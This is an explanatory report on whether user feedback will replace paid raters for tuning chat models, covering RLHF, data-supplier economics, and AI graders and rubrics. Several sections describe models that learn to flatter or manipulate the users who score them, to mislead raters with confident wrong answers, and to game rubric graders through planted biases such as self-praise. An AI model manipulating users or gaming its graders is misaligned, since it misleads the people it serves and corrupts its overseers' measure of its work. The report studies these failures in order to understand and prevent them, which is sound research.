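# Will user feedback replace paid raters as the training signal for chat models?

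## What it means for the rater and the user to be different people

A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers written messages in ordinary language. Developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, they train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The network can then continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions helpfully. In post-training, or tuning, developers use examples and scores to train it to do so. Tuning determines how long a model's answers are, what it refuses, and whether it tells someone that their business plan is bad.

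Developers have mostly got training feedback from paid raters, who are contractors or employees hired to score, compare or rewrite model responses. But a company with a popular product also collects judgements from its users, who press a thumbs-up button, complain, or come back the next day. Each of these acts is a deployment signal. It is explicit if the user means it as a judgement (the thumbs-up, the complaint) and implicit if the developer has to infer the judgement from behaviour (the return visit). Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave three reasons for the growing interest in such signals: they cost the developer nothing, they track the satisfaction and engagement on which the business depends, and they could help the developer adapt the model to each person.

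A paid rater usually scores a conversation between the model and someone else, while a user scores a reply the model wrote to them. This affects whether training rewards a model for manipulating the person it is talking to.

### How developers tune a chat model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as still the dominant way to fit a model to human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and trained the model in three steps.

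The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers tuned the pre-trained network to imitate them. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score predicting how a rater would judge the response. The difference between two responses' scores is the predicted log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other, so equal scores mean even odds and a difference of one means that the rater would pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model wrote responses to 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. No human labelled anything at this stage. A penalty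 for moving too far from the imitation-trained model limited how much the training could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The contractors preferred the largest tuned model's answers to those of the untuned GPT-3 85% of the time. The reward models also predicted new contractors' preferences reasonably well. In a test that split the contractors into groups, the models were 69.6% accurate for contractors whose rankings they had not been trained on, against 72.4% for those whose rankings they had. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

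OpenAI's later practice follows the same outline with more components. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tuning ChatGPT on ideal responses and then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

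Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers and had contractors judge the responses. This is rater separation, meaning that the person who scores a response is not the user it was written for. They acknowledged that a rater who has only the prompt may misread what the customer wanted.

### When influencing a user pays

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, gave a definition of incentive that fits this case. A training process contains an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward that the system receives during training. An incentive to influence a person therefore requires a causal path that runs from the system's action, through the person, to the reward. (Whether the system ends up acting on the incentive is a separate matter, since training may be too short or too weak to find the behaviour.)

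A reply can change the user's mood, opinions or trust in the model. Training rewards that change only if the user supplies the score and the score counts towards the reply that caused the change.

Suppose a man wants to open a café and asks a model what it thinks of his plan, in which rent takes most of the expected income. The model can point out the rent problem or praise the plan. He then asks for a letter to his bank, and the model writes the same competent letter in either case. If the model was candid about the rent, he scores the letter 6 out of 10. If it praised the plan, he gives the letter an 8, because he is in a better mood and trusts the model more. A separate rater with no stake in the café gives it a 6 both times.

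The developer must also decide which replies a score is used to train the model on. Under single-reply credit, the score for the letter is used only for the letter, while under conversation credit it is used for both replies. The last column adds a second score, for the first reply. All the numbers are invented. Here the man gives candour a 5 and praise an 8, and the separate rater, who can see the problem with the rent, gives candour a 7 and praise a 4.

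| Who scores | What a score trains | Gain from praise, if only the letter has a score | Gain from praise, if both replies have scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rater | That reply only | 0 | −3 |
| Separate rater | The whole conversation | 0 | −3 |
| The user | That reply only | 0 | +3 |
| The user | The whole conversation | +2 | +5 |

With a score for the letter alone, praise is rewarded in one of the four arrangements. When the man scores the letter and the credit stops there, his extra two points reward a letter that was the same either way, and the algorithm never connects them with the praise. Once he scores the first reply too, praise adds three points immediately under either kind of credit. A reply always receives credit for its own score, so limiting credit offers no protection within a single turn. Only separating the rater from the user does. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues,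 2025) makes the same point about its own method, which trains each step on that step's reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will prove. The method was designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward over several steps without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *MONA* states that the method cannot cure sycophancy (telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them) in individual replies.

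Conversation credit also gives the model a reason to influence how the user rates later replies. Suppose the first reply advises the café owner not to bother showing the plan to an accountant. He finds this slightly odd and gives it a 4 where a candid reply would have earned a 5, but he now relies on the model and gives the letter an 8 instead of a 6. Single-reply credit discourages the advice because it lost a point, while conversation credit encourages it because the two scores together rose by one. Farquhar and colleagues proved that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas one-step training limits that incentive to the current step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a starker example, in which a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100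 points because Bob dislikes the first push, but once converted he awards 100 points for each further push, so the system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third.

Crediting a model for effects further in the future does not always make its behaviour worse. The same work models clickbait, which wins a click today but erodes the user's trust later. In that case the shortest horizon produces the bad behaviour and a longer one removes it. If the café closed after a year and the man's verdict then counted, praise would score worse, but the conversation ends the same afternoon, before he can give that verdict.

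InstructGPT met neither condition, because contractors supplied the judgements and each training episode ended after a single response. Assigning credit within a conversation has since become an active research topic, partly because one score at the end of a long exchange doesn't show which turn helped (the "credit assignment" problem). *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling people's emotions, rewards each turn according to the change in a simulated user's emotional state. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) credits a simulated user's next reaction to the turn just before it, and the final result to the whole conversation.

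Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulated users on real chat logs to rate each reply from 1 to 5, then tuned a small assistant to maximise the average rating over three-turn conversations. The assistant met 41% of the requirements on a checklist test of task quality, up from 29%. This matched an assistant trained on scores from a separate judge model and took less than half the computation. The checklist does not measure flattery, so the result shows only a gain in usefulness. The ratings used to train the simulators covered only what a person could check at a glance, because the researchers judged that users cannot realistically verify facts in depth. Training over much longer conversations is still hard. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps with simulated users and found the training unstable. They saw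 no marked increase in harm compared with one or two steps, which they attributed to a weak optimiser.

### What separation does not prevent

Separating raters from users protects users partly because, as Williams and colleagues note, a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. Training can therefore reward only tricks that work on annotators on average. Users reveal things about themselves in their messages, so when they are the raters, the model can tailor its tricks to each of them.

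Paying raters does not by itself provide this protection. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic paid crowdworkers to talk to the model and choose between two possible replies at each turn, so the raters were also the users. Williams and colleagues single out this set-up as the main exception to their point, because the conversation reveals information about the rater. Unlike a developer relying on ordinary user feedback, Anthropic could still instruct its raters, and it told them that "lying isn't helpful".

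Having different people as rater and user also doesn't stop a model from misleading both. If confident prose persuades a typical user that a wrong answer is right, it persuades a typical rater too, and training will reinforce it. Carroll and colleagues suggested that this may be why language models so often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead outside annotators on factual and coding questions. Crediting each reply separately does not help either, since Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method leaves an incentive to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well.

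The separation can also fail if the rater sympathizes with the user. The zeros and minus threes in the table apply only if she judges the replies on their merits. If she rates them by what the café owner would have liked to hear, or takes his delighted second message as proof that the first reply was good, his approval affects the reward through her ratings.

### Five ways to use deployment data

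Developers can draw on their users' behaviour without letting users act as raters. The uses below are ordered roughly from the weakest influence on the model to the strongest.

1. Users' messages serve as prompts, and others rate the responses. Ouyang and colleagues did this with messages from customers who had seen a notice about it, at most 200 from each. Users thereby affect which requests the model practises on, but not what counts as a good answer.
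2. User behaviour decides which model to launch. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get a new model, the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A choice between two finished models carries one yes or no, which is very little beside the thousands of scores in a training run. It does, however, reflect everything the new model did to its users during the trial, and Carroll and colleagues warned, about recommender systems, that repeated rounds of adjustment and retraining may push towards manipulation even without reinforcement learning.
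3. User approval selects training examples. The developer keeps conversations that users liked and tunes the model to imitate them. Approval now acts on individual responses, and over many rounds the effect may come close to that of a reward: in preliminary tests with simulated users, Williams and colleagues got similar results from a variant of Expert Iteration, which trains a model on its own best outputs.
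4. User approval forms one weighted part of the reward, next to signals from raters or automatic checks. OpenAI added thumbs data in this way to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy.
5. User behaviour is the direct reward in live training. The developer releases a model, collects its users' reactions, updates the model on them, and repeats.

Only the first of these keeps the rater and the user fully separate. In the others, much depends on which signal the developer uses. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, so the developer can credit that reply alone. A return visit isn't tied to any particular reply, so a developer who trains on return visits has to spread the credit over at least a whole conversation, which also creates an incentive to prepare the user to return.

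### What "main source of training signal" means

"The training signal" can mean the source that most influences how the model behaves in chat, the one used in the most training steps, or the one the developer spends the most on. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, a reward model produced every score, so it would be the main source by number of steps, but it only reproduced the rankings of a few dozen contractors. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where the reward comes from checking the final answer, can take up most of a training run without determining how the model behaves in chat. A developer may also spend most of its data budget on a small number of doctors, lawyers and programmers.

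Influence is harder to observe than the other two. A signal's influence is how much the model's chat behaviour would change if the developer removed that signal and trained again, which is not the same as its nominal weight. Suppose raters' scores have a weight of 0.8 but differ by only 0.1 between two candidate responses, while user approval has a weight of 0.2 and differs by a full point. The raters' scores then shift the total by 0.08 and user approval shifts it by 0.2, so user approval determines which response scores higher. Where a developer combines several rewards, the primary reward signal is the one with the most influence on the trained model. OpenAI used that term in 2025 for the signal that, in its assessment, had kept sycophancy in check until the thumbs data and other changes weakened it, though it gave no weights. The question of whether user feedback will replace paid raters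 is about influence on chat behaviour, so from here on "main source" means the source with the most influence.

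## What expert ratings cost and who is paying for them

The economic case for user feedback is that users rate responses for free, while developers pay experts such as doctors by the hour. If experts became expensive enough, developers might have to rely on user ratings instead, whatever the effect on the model. Developers now pay far more per hour for human judgement than they did a few years ago, but so far they have kept buying more of it.

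### From crowd workers to specialists

Developers used to buy a lot of human judgement from people without special training. *Feeding the machine*, a feature in The Verge (Dzieza and Field, 2025), traces the business back to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where thousands of people labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies. Scale AI later ran a platform on which workers drew boxes around traffic cones to train self-driving cars. Chatbots made the work harder because, for example, judging medical advice takes medical training. Surge AI, which became Scale's main rival, recruited more selectively and paid around $30 an hour.

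Even careful preference ratings had limits. Models learned tricks, such as telling the user that he had made an excellent point, and when experts judged the answers, models often learned only to sound more expert. Reinforcement learning worked better in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. Nobody has a comparable test for a legal brief, so developers began paying lawyers, consultants and other professionals to describe in detail what good work in their fields contains.

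That demand turned several recruiting firms into data suppliers. Mercor began in 2023 as an agency for hiring software engineers overseas, and early in 2024 Scale asked it for 1,200 of them. Mercor soon started selling to the laboratories directly. Handshake, a job site for students, and Turing, a staffing agency, made similar moves. Kim's investor profile *Mercor* (2026) collects revenue figures for several of these firms. Mercor's numbers come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (2026). Handshake's latest numbers come from two people who spoke to the same publication for *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. "Annualised" means recent sales scaled up to a full year.

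| Supplier | Reported revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion in 2024 | Kim |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024; $2 billion expected for 2025 | Dzieza and Field |
| Mercor | About $360 million in 2025; $614 million in the first half of 2026 | The Information |
| Turing | About $300 million, annualised, early 2025 | Kim |
| Handshake (AI training only) | $150 million, annualised, November 2025; nearly $1 billion, annualised, during 2026 | Dzieza and Field; The Information |

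Investors and industry insiders told Dzieza and Field that AI companies would spend over $10 billion on training data in 2025, most of it from about five buyers. Both reporters call this a rough estimate. The 2025 figures in the table add up to only about $4 billion, using Surge's 2024 revenue in place of its 2025 revenue and including Scale's AI applications business. The other $6 billion would have to come from Surge's growth, dozens of smaller suppliers and data that the laboratories buy or make in other ways. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a TIME estimate of about $1 billion a year for each major laboratory, or $5 billion for five of them. Inc. Russia, following Business Insider, reports a much lower Gartner estimate, with spending on data for AI at less than $1 billion in 2025 and almost $6.5 billion in 2027. Surge alone took in more than $1 billion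 in 2024, so Gartner must be counting something narrower. A 2025 total between $4 billion and $10 billion seems the safest estimate.

### Mercor's books and its customers

Mercor's revenue is gross, so it includes the contractors' share. The $614 million for the first half of 2026 was 70% more than the revenue for all of 2025. Sacra's *Mercor*, another profile for investors, puts the contractors' share at 60 to 70%. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, puts it at two-thirds and gives a gross margin of 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026.

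Sales of $614 million over 181 days come to $3.4 million a day. Contractors would receive $2.0 to $2.4 million of that, which is consistent with the company disclosures Sacra cites of payouts above $2 million a day. Kim's figures for October 2025 are less consistent. He reports payouts above $1.5 million a day, which at the same share implies sales of at least $780 million a year, but he puts annualised revenue at $450 million. The payout figure may describe only busy days.

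About 91% of the revenue in the first half of 2026, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Palazzolo reports in a column for The Information, *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, that individual teams or researchers at the laboratories often strike their own deals, while OpenAI has a central data team. The smaller contracts run from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

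Chinese developers buy from the same suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

Mercor's sales kept rising in the autumn of 2026. Foody, who runs the company, announced on 10 November that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). The same day he claimed gross sales of $250 million for the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. If contractors still receive the same share of sales, they now get around $5 million a day. Foody credits some of the growth to ordinary companies that have started to evaluate and train their own models, so the laboratories' purchases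 may have grown more slowly than total sales.

Laboratories have dropped suppliers over neutrality and security, not price. Meta's rivals left Scale in June 2025 after Meta bought 49% of it, because they no longer trusted it to be neutral, and demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

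### The price of one judgement

Pay varies widely by profession. Lu reports pay from $15 an hour for entry-level annotators to more than $500 for specialists. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the headline rate in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) is $1,000. Advertised rates may apply to few people, so Mercor's average of about $85 an hour is a better basis for a calculation.

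If an expert earning $85 an hour takes 20 minutes to compare two answers, she receives $28.33. The developer pays about $40 if she gets 70% of the payment, or $47 if she gets 60%. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons cost $4.0 to $4.7 million, about the size of the larger contracts that Palazzolo describes.

Longer tasks cost more to judge. When a model drafts a contract or builds a spreadsheet that would take a professional a full day, the reviewer has to open the files and check the reasoning. The table is based on the assumptions that a review takes a quarter of the time the task would take a person, and that the supplier's cut is the same at every pay rate.

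| What the expert does | Time | Bill for one, at $85 an hour | Bill for 100,000, at $85 an hour | Bill for 100,000, at $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two chat answers | 20 minutes | $40–47 | $4.0–4.7 million | $19–22 million |
| Reviews the output of an eight-hour task | 2 hours | $243–283 | $24–28 million | $114–133 million |
| Reviews the output of a 40-hour task | 10 hours | $1,214–1,417 | $121–142 million | $571–667 million |

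The quarter is only a guess. Automatic tests can shorten the review of a program, but a reviewer who suspects that a legal brief cites invented cases has to look up every case it cites.

These prices also apply only if the developer accepts every judgement. Buteau argues in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that buyers should compare suppliers by cost per accepted output, because a $40-an-hour contributor may cost less overall than a $12-an-hour one whose work needs correcting. If the developer pays for every comparison but rejects one in four, the price of a usable one rises from $40–47 to $54–63.

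Even so, expert ratings cost little compared with computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion the following year. A hundred thousand expert comparisons would take about 0.015% of the 2026 budget. The most expensive entry in the table, lawyers reviewing week-long tasks, would take about 2%. OpenAI would have to buy around 70 million 20-minute comparisons to spend a tenth of the budget. Mercor's sales to all foundation-model makers in the first half of 2026, doubled to cover a year, come to about $1.1 billion, or 3.5% of what one of those customers, OpenAI, plans to spend on training that year.

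Ratings look less trivial under the higher industry estimate. If five companies had split $10 billion evenly in 2025, each would have spent $2 billion, about 6% of OpenAI's $32 billion training budget for the following year. That is a noticeable expense, but a company that can plan to double a budget of that size isn't going to change how it trains its models to save part of $2 billion. Cost alone will not force the largest laboratories to switch to user feedback.

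A smaller developer with $10 million to tune an open model would spend more than 40% of it on 100,000 expert comparisons. It could buy fewer. InstructGPT's reward model used rankings for about 33,000 prompts, which would cost $1.3 to $1.6 million at 20 minutes per prompt and Mercor's average pay. Small developers still have the strongest financial reason to use free feedback from their customers.

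### Why money doesn't buy enough good judgement

Even a laboratory with unlimited funds would face a shortage of qualified people. Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but Sacra puts the number active in a given week at a little over 30,000. *Humans in the machine*, published by bianet, cites Mercor's claim that it accepts only 1 to 2% of applicants. Most of those accepted work few hours. Kim's figures for October 2025, with 30,000 contractors earning a total of $1.5 million a day at $85 an hour, imply an average of about four hours a week each.

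The number of available experts limits how fast ratings can arrive, whereas a user's thumbs-up arrives the same day. A hundred thousand comparisons at 20 minutes each take about 33,000 hours, which Mercor's whole pool could supply in about two days at that pace. But if the comparisons are about heart disease and only 100 cardiologists are willing to do them, the work takes more than a year and a half, and by then the developer will have replaced the model. Higher pay would bring in more cardiologists and longer hours, up to a point.

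Raters often disagree, so a developer may pay several of them to judge the same comparison. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Suppose that each comparison has one answer most qualified people would choose, and that each rater independently chooses it with probability *p*. Two raters then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.73 when *p* is about 0.84. If the developer asks three raters and goes with the majority, it gets the commonly preferred answer 93% of the time, nine percentage points more often than with one rater. Each comparison then costs $121 to $142 and takes three times as many expert hours. Professionals judging work in their own field may agree more often than InstructGPT's contractors did, or less often if good practitioners in that field differ.

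The expert also has to spot what is wrong with a model's answer. Suppliers ask contractors for "stumpers", requests that the client's model can't yet handle, and these get harder to find as models improve. One contractor with a master's degree in linguistics had a year of steady work writing rubrics. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers for any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The project ended, and five months later he still had no new project.

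Paying expert raters more can buy longer reviews, which catch errors that hurried ones miss. But the extra time helps only when the expert knows more about the problem than the model does or can check its answer some other way. Users have the same difficulty, since most of them know less than the expert, but they sometimes learn how things turned out, such as whether a program ran or a bank accepted a letter.

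### What the money buys now

Preference ratings are only one of the products that data suppliers sell. Kim lists four that Mercor supplies: rankings of a model's answers, example answers written by experts, rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading a response), and simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks. No supplier publishes a breakdown of its revenue by product. Edwin Chen, who founded Surge, told Dzieza and Field that the laboratories were buying more of both the older and the newer kinds of data.

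The time each product takes gives a rough idea of where the money goes. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that they often spent ten hours or more on each one, and industry sources said that laboratories ordered tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for each training run. At $85 an hour, a ten-hour rubric costs a developer $1,214 to $1,417, thirty times as much as a 20-minute comparison, and 100,000 of them cost $121 to $142 million. A developer that bought equal numbers of rubrics and comparisons would spend about 3% of the total on the comparisons. The rubrics can still be better value, because an AI grader can apply each one to any number of responses.

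The practice environments need experts too. In an example from ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a developer wants a model that makes better slides, so a supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint for the model to practise in, then hires consultants and designers to write the rubric or grade sample decks. Other environments need fewer experts and more records of real work, such as a company's old code with its bugs and the fixes its engineers made. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated business software, in July 2026, and Foody plans to spend part of the new $750 million on more environments. EconoTimes notes that the $500 million estimate for Chinese spending does not separate environments from other data.

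Inc. Russia reports that Micro1, a smaller supplier, plans to spend $1 billion in a year on companies' internal data, paying a medium-sized firm $100,000 to $2 million. Under one of its three schemes, Micro1 gives a company an unfinished AI agent and collects the company's feedback on its work. The raters are then also the users, even though the feedback is paid for. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has pointed out that its users produce the kind of data that AI laboratories pay for.

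In most of the new work, raters and users are still different people. A lawyer is not acting as a user when she ranks two drafts of a contract or when she writes criteria for a good one. Increasingly, she writes the criteria and a machine applies them. Developers are moving this way more because expert judgement is scarce than because it is expensive, since a rubric lets them reuse judgement that they cannot easily buy again.

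The shift is unpleasant for the contractors. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria enjoyed watching her earnings add up until the client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. The project's workforce then tripled, leaving more people to compete for the same tasks. Her account and the linguist's would make sense if laboratories buy work in one subject until the model has learned what they wanted, then move on to another. The two accounts don't show that overall demand is falling, since Mercor's sales grew several times over between late 2025 and late 2026.

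Palazzolo doubts that the boom will last, because the data firms have little to protect them from competitors. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, expects it to continue. He told Dzieza and Field that if models generalised as well as the laboratories hope, they would need less human data as they improved, but that spending has risen and improvements have come from ever more specialised datasets. Foody, who sells such datasets, agrees.

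Demand for a particular kind of human data can still collapse. Appen, an Australian firm that labelled data for Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon, lost 97% of its market value between August 2020 and the end of 2025. Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from foundation-model makers by 2030, mainly because it hopes to sell much more to other customers.

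## AI graders, rubrics and automatic checks as a cheaper substitute

A developer that can't buy enough expert ratings can use software to score responses instead of relying on user feedback. The software can be an AI grader, which is a language model that scores another model's responses, or an ordinary program that checks whether an answer is right. People still write the principles, criteria or tests that set the standard, but they no longer look at most of the responses.

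### Judging by written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to train models to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the steps. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a list of written principles and rewrites it. After tuning on the rewritten answers, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI grader picks the one that fits the principles better. The rest of the training resembles InstructGPT's, except that the reward model learns from the grader's choices instead of contractors' rankings. People have to choose the principles, but according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) they no longer have to produce tens of thousands of preference labels.

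AI graders substitute fairly well for human raters on average. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites Lee and colleagues, who found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue. It also cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another.

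AI graders make more systematic mistakes than human raters, though. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias". Taking the majority vote of three human raters reduces the noise, but asking one AI grader three times helps much less, because a grader that overrates long answers will overrate them every time.

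### Rubrics

A rubric can list criteria for a single question, which leaves less to the grader's judgment than a principle such as "be helpful". In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such rubrics to train a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions.

One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows the rubric with the weights from one version of the training. Suppose a response calculates the formula's dose correctly and then recommends the full 780.

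| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only part of the total | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | No (calculation only) |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 0.7 | Yes |
| Explains what the blood values mean for treatment | 0.3 | No |
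| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so this bad recommendation still gets 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32. The model wrote sixteen responses to each question, the grader (GPT-4o-mini) scored them all, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Another version, in which the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten, worked better than the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained that way scored up to 31% higher than one trained on marks out of ten given without a rubric.

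Experts contributed only indirectly, because other language models wrote the rubrics, using the reference answers in place of expert guidance. In a smaller test on HealthBench questions, training with physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for machine-written rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0% for machine-written rubrics without them. Having a good reference answer seems to have mattered more than whether a physician or a model wrote the rubric.

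### Rewards that a program can check

If a question has a definite answer, a program can replace the grader. It extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the known one and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. Gunjal and colleagues treat such a check as a rubric with a single criterion. *K2-Think* (2025), a report on a reasoning system, describes a reinforcement learning stage with nearly 92,000 checkable prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The system's developers chose checkable rewards partly to avoid the cost and complexity of training on preferences.

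A pass or fail result doesn't show how the model reached the answer or whether its explanation was useful. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used checkable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. Most chat needs the rubrics, because a program that can calculate what share of a café's income goes on rent still can't judge how well the model broke the news to the owner.

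### What a thousand grades cost

Providers charge for language models by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose a grader reads 2,000 tokens for each response (the question, the response and the rubric) and writes 500 tokens of verdicts. At the standard rates on OpenAI's price list in late September 2026, grading 1,000 responses costs $0.45 with GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, and $9 with the stronger GPT-6 Sol. The previous Luna would have cost $1.00 at the prices that took effect on 30 July, given in OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*.

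A rubric that takes ten hours to write costs $1,214 to $1,417, far more than the grading. With Sol as the grader, the rubric and the grading of 1,000 responses together cost $1,223 to $1,426, or about $1.22 to $1.43 per response. Paying an expert to compare the same responses in pairs, at 20 minutes a pair, would cost $20,000 to $24,000, more than sixteen times as much.

That saving depends on using the rubric a thousand times. If a rubric takes ten hours to write and an expert spends ten minutes on each response in a pair, the rubric is cheaper only after about 60 responses. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria. The model answered each prompt eight times in each of five passes, so each rubric graded 40 responses. Grading with Gemini 3 Flash cost about $12 in total, or roughly $1 per 1,000 responses. But if each rubric had taken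 ten hours to write, the rubrics would have cost $30 to $35 per response, more than having the expert grade the responses herself.

Developers can get past 60 by sampling more responses to each prompt, or by keeping the rubrics to train later models. They can also have a model draft the rubric from an expert's answer, which the expert can write faster than a rubric. Using one general rubric for every question would be cheapest, but Gunjal and colleagues got worse results that way than with question-specific rubrics.

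### How much of the training uses each method

Developers disclose more about which training signals they use than about how much weight each one gets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek used rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify, and GLM-5's developers defined criteria for chat and role-play that include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey describes such practices as often "only partially documented". In 2025, OpenAI likewise listed several reward signals for ChatGPT without giving their weights.

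*K2-Think* comes closest to showing what share of the training signal comes from automatic checks, because its reinforcement learning stage uses prompts with checkable answers. But the system was built for reasoning, and an imitation stage came first. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes separate stages for imitation, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, though the length of a stage doesn't measure its influence. The claim that AI graders already supply most of the training signal at the leading laboratories is therefore an inference, supported mainly by the number of rubrics those laboratories buy.

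### Separation without human raters

When an AI grader replaces the human rater, the user still doesn't determine the reward. In the café example, a grader given only the bank letter and a list of criteria scores the letter the same whatever the man's mood, so the earlier praise can't affect the reward by influencing him.

Developers can unintentionally let user approval back into the training signal. If a grader reads the whole conversation, the man's delighted thanks may raise its score, just as they may raise a human rater's. If the developer tuned the grader on thumbs-ups, approval like his already affects its scores. A grader that plays the part of the user, as the simulated users of Naous and colleagues did, rewards whatever would have pleased him.

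An AI grader also gives the model a fixed target. Human annotators differ from one another, but a single AI grader has one set of biases, and the model gets thousands of attempts to find them. The model still can't tailor its tricks to a particular user, but it can learn to exploit those biases instead of writing better answers.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Zheng and colleagues found that AI judges gave better marks to longer answers, to their own outputs and to answers in certain positions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added biases of this kind to test their effect on training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on rubric scores plus a half-point bonus for any response with a chosen feature, such as particular words or a sentence praising the response itself.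 In six of eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without an added bias and 36.1% after training with the self-praise bonus.

The bonus was large, since the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. The biases of real graders may therefore do less damage. But the model exploited a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. Thorough answers are often long, so a bias toward length may be dangerous.

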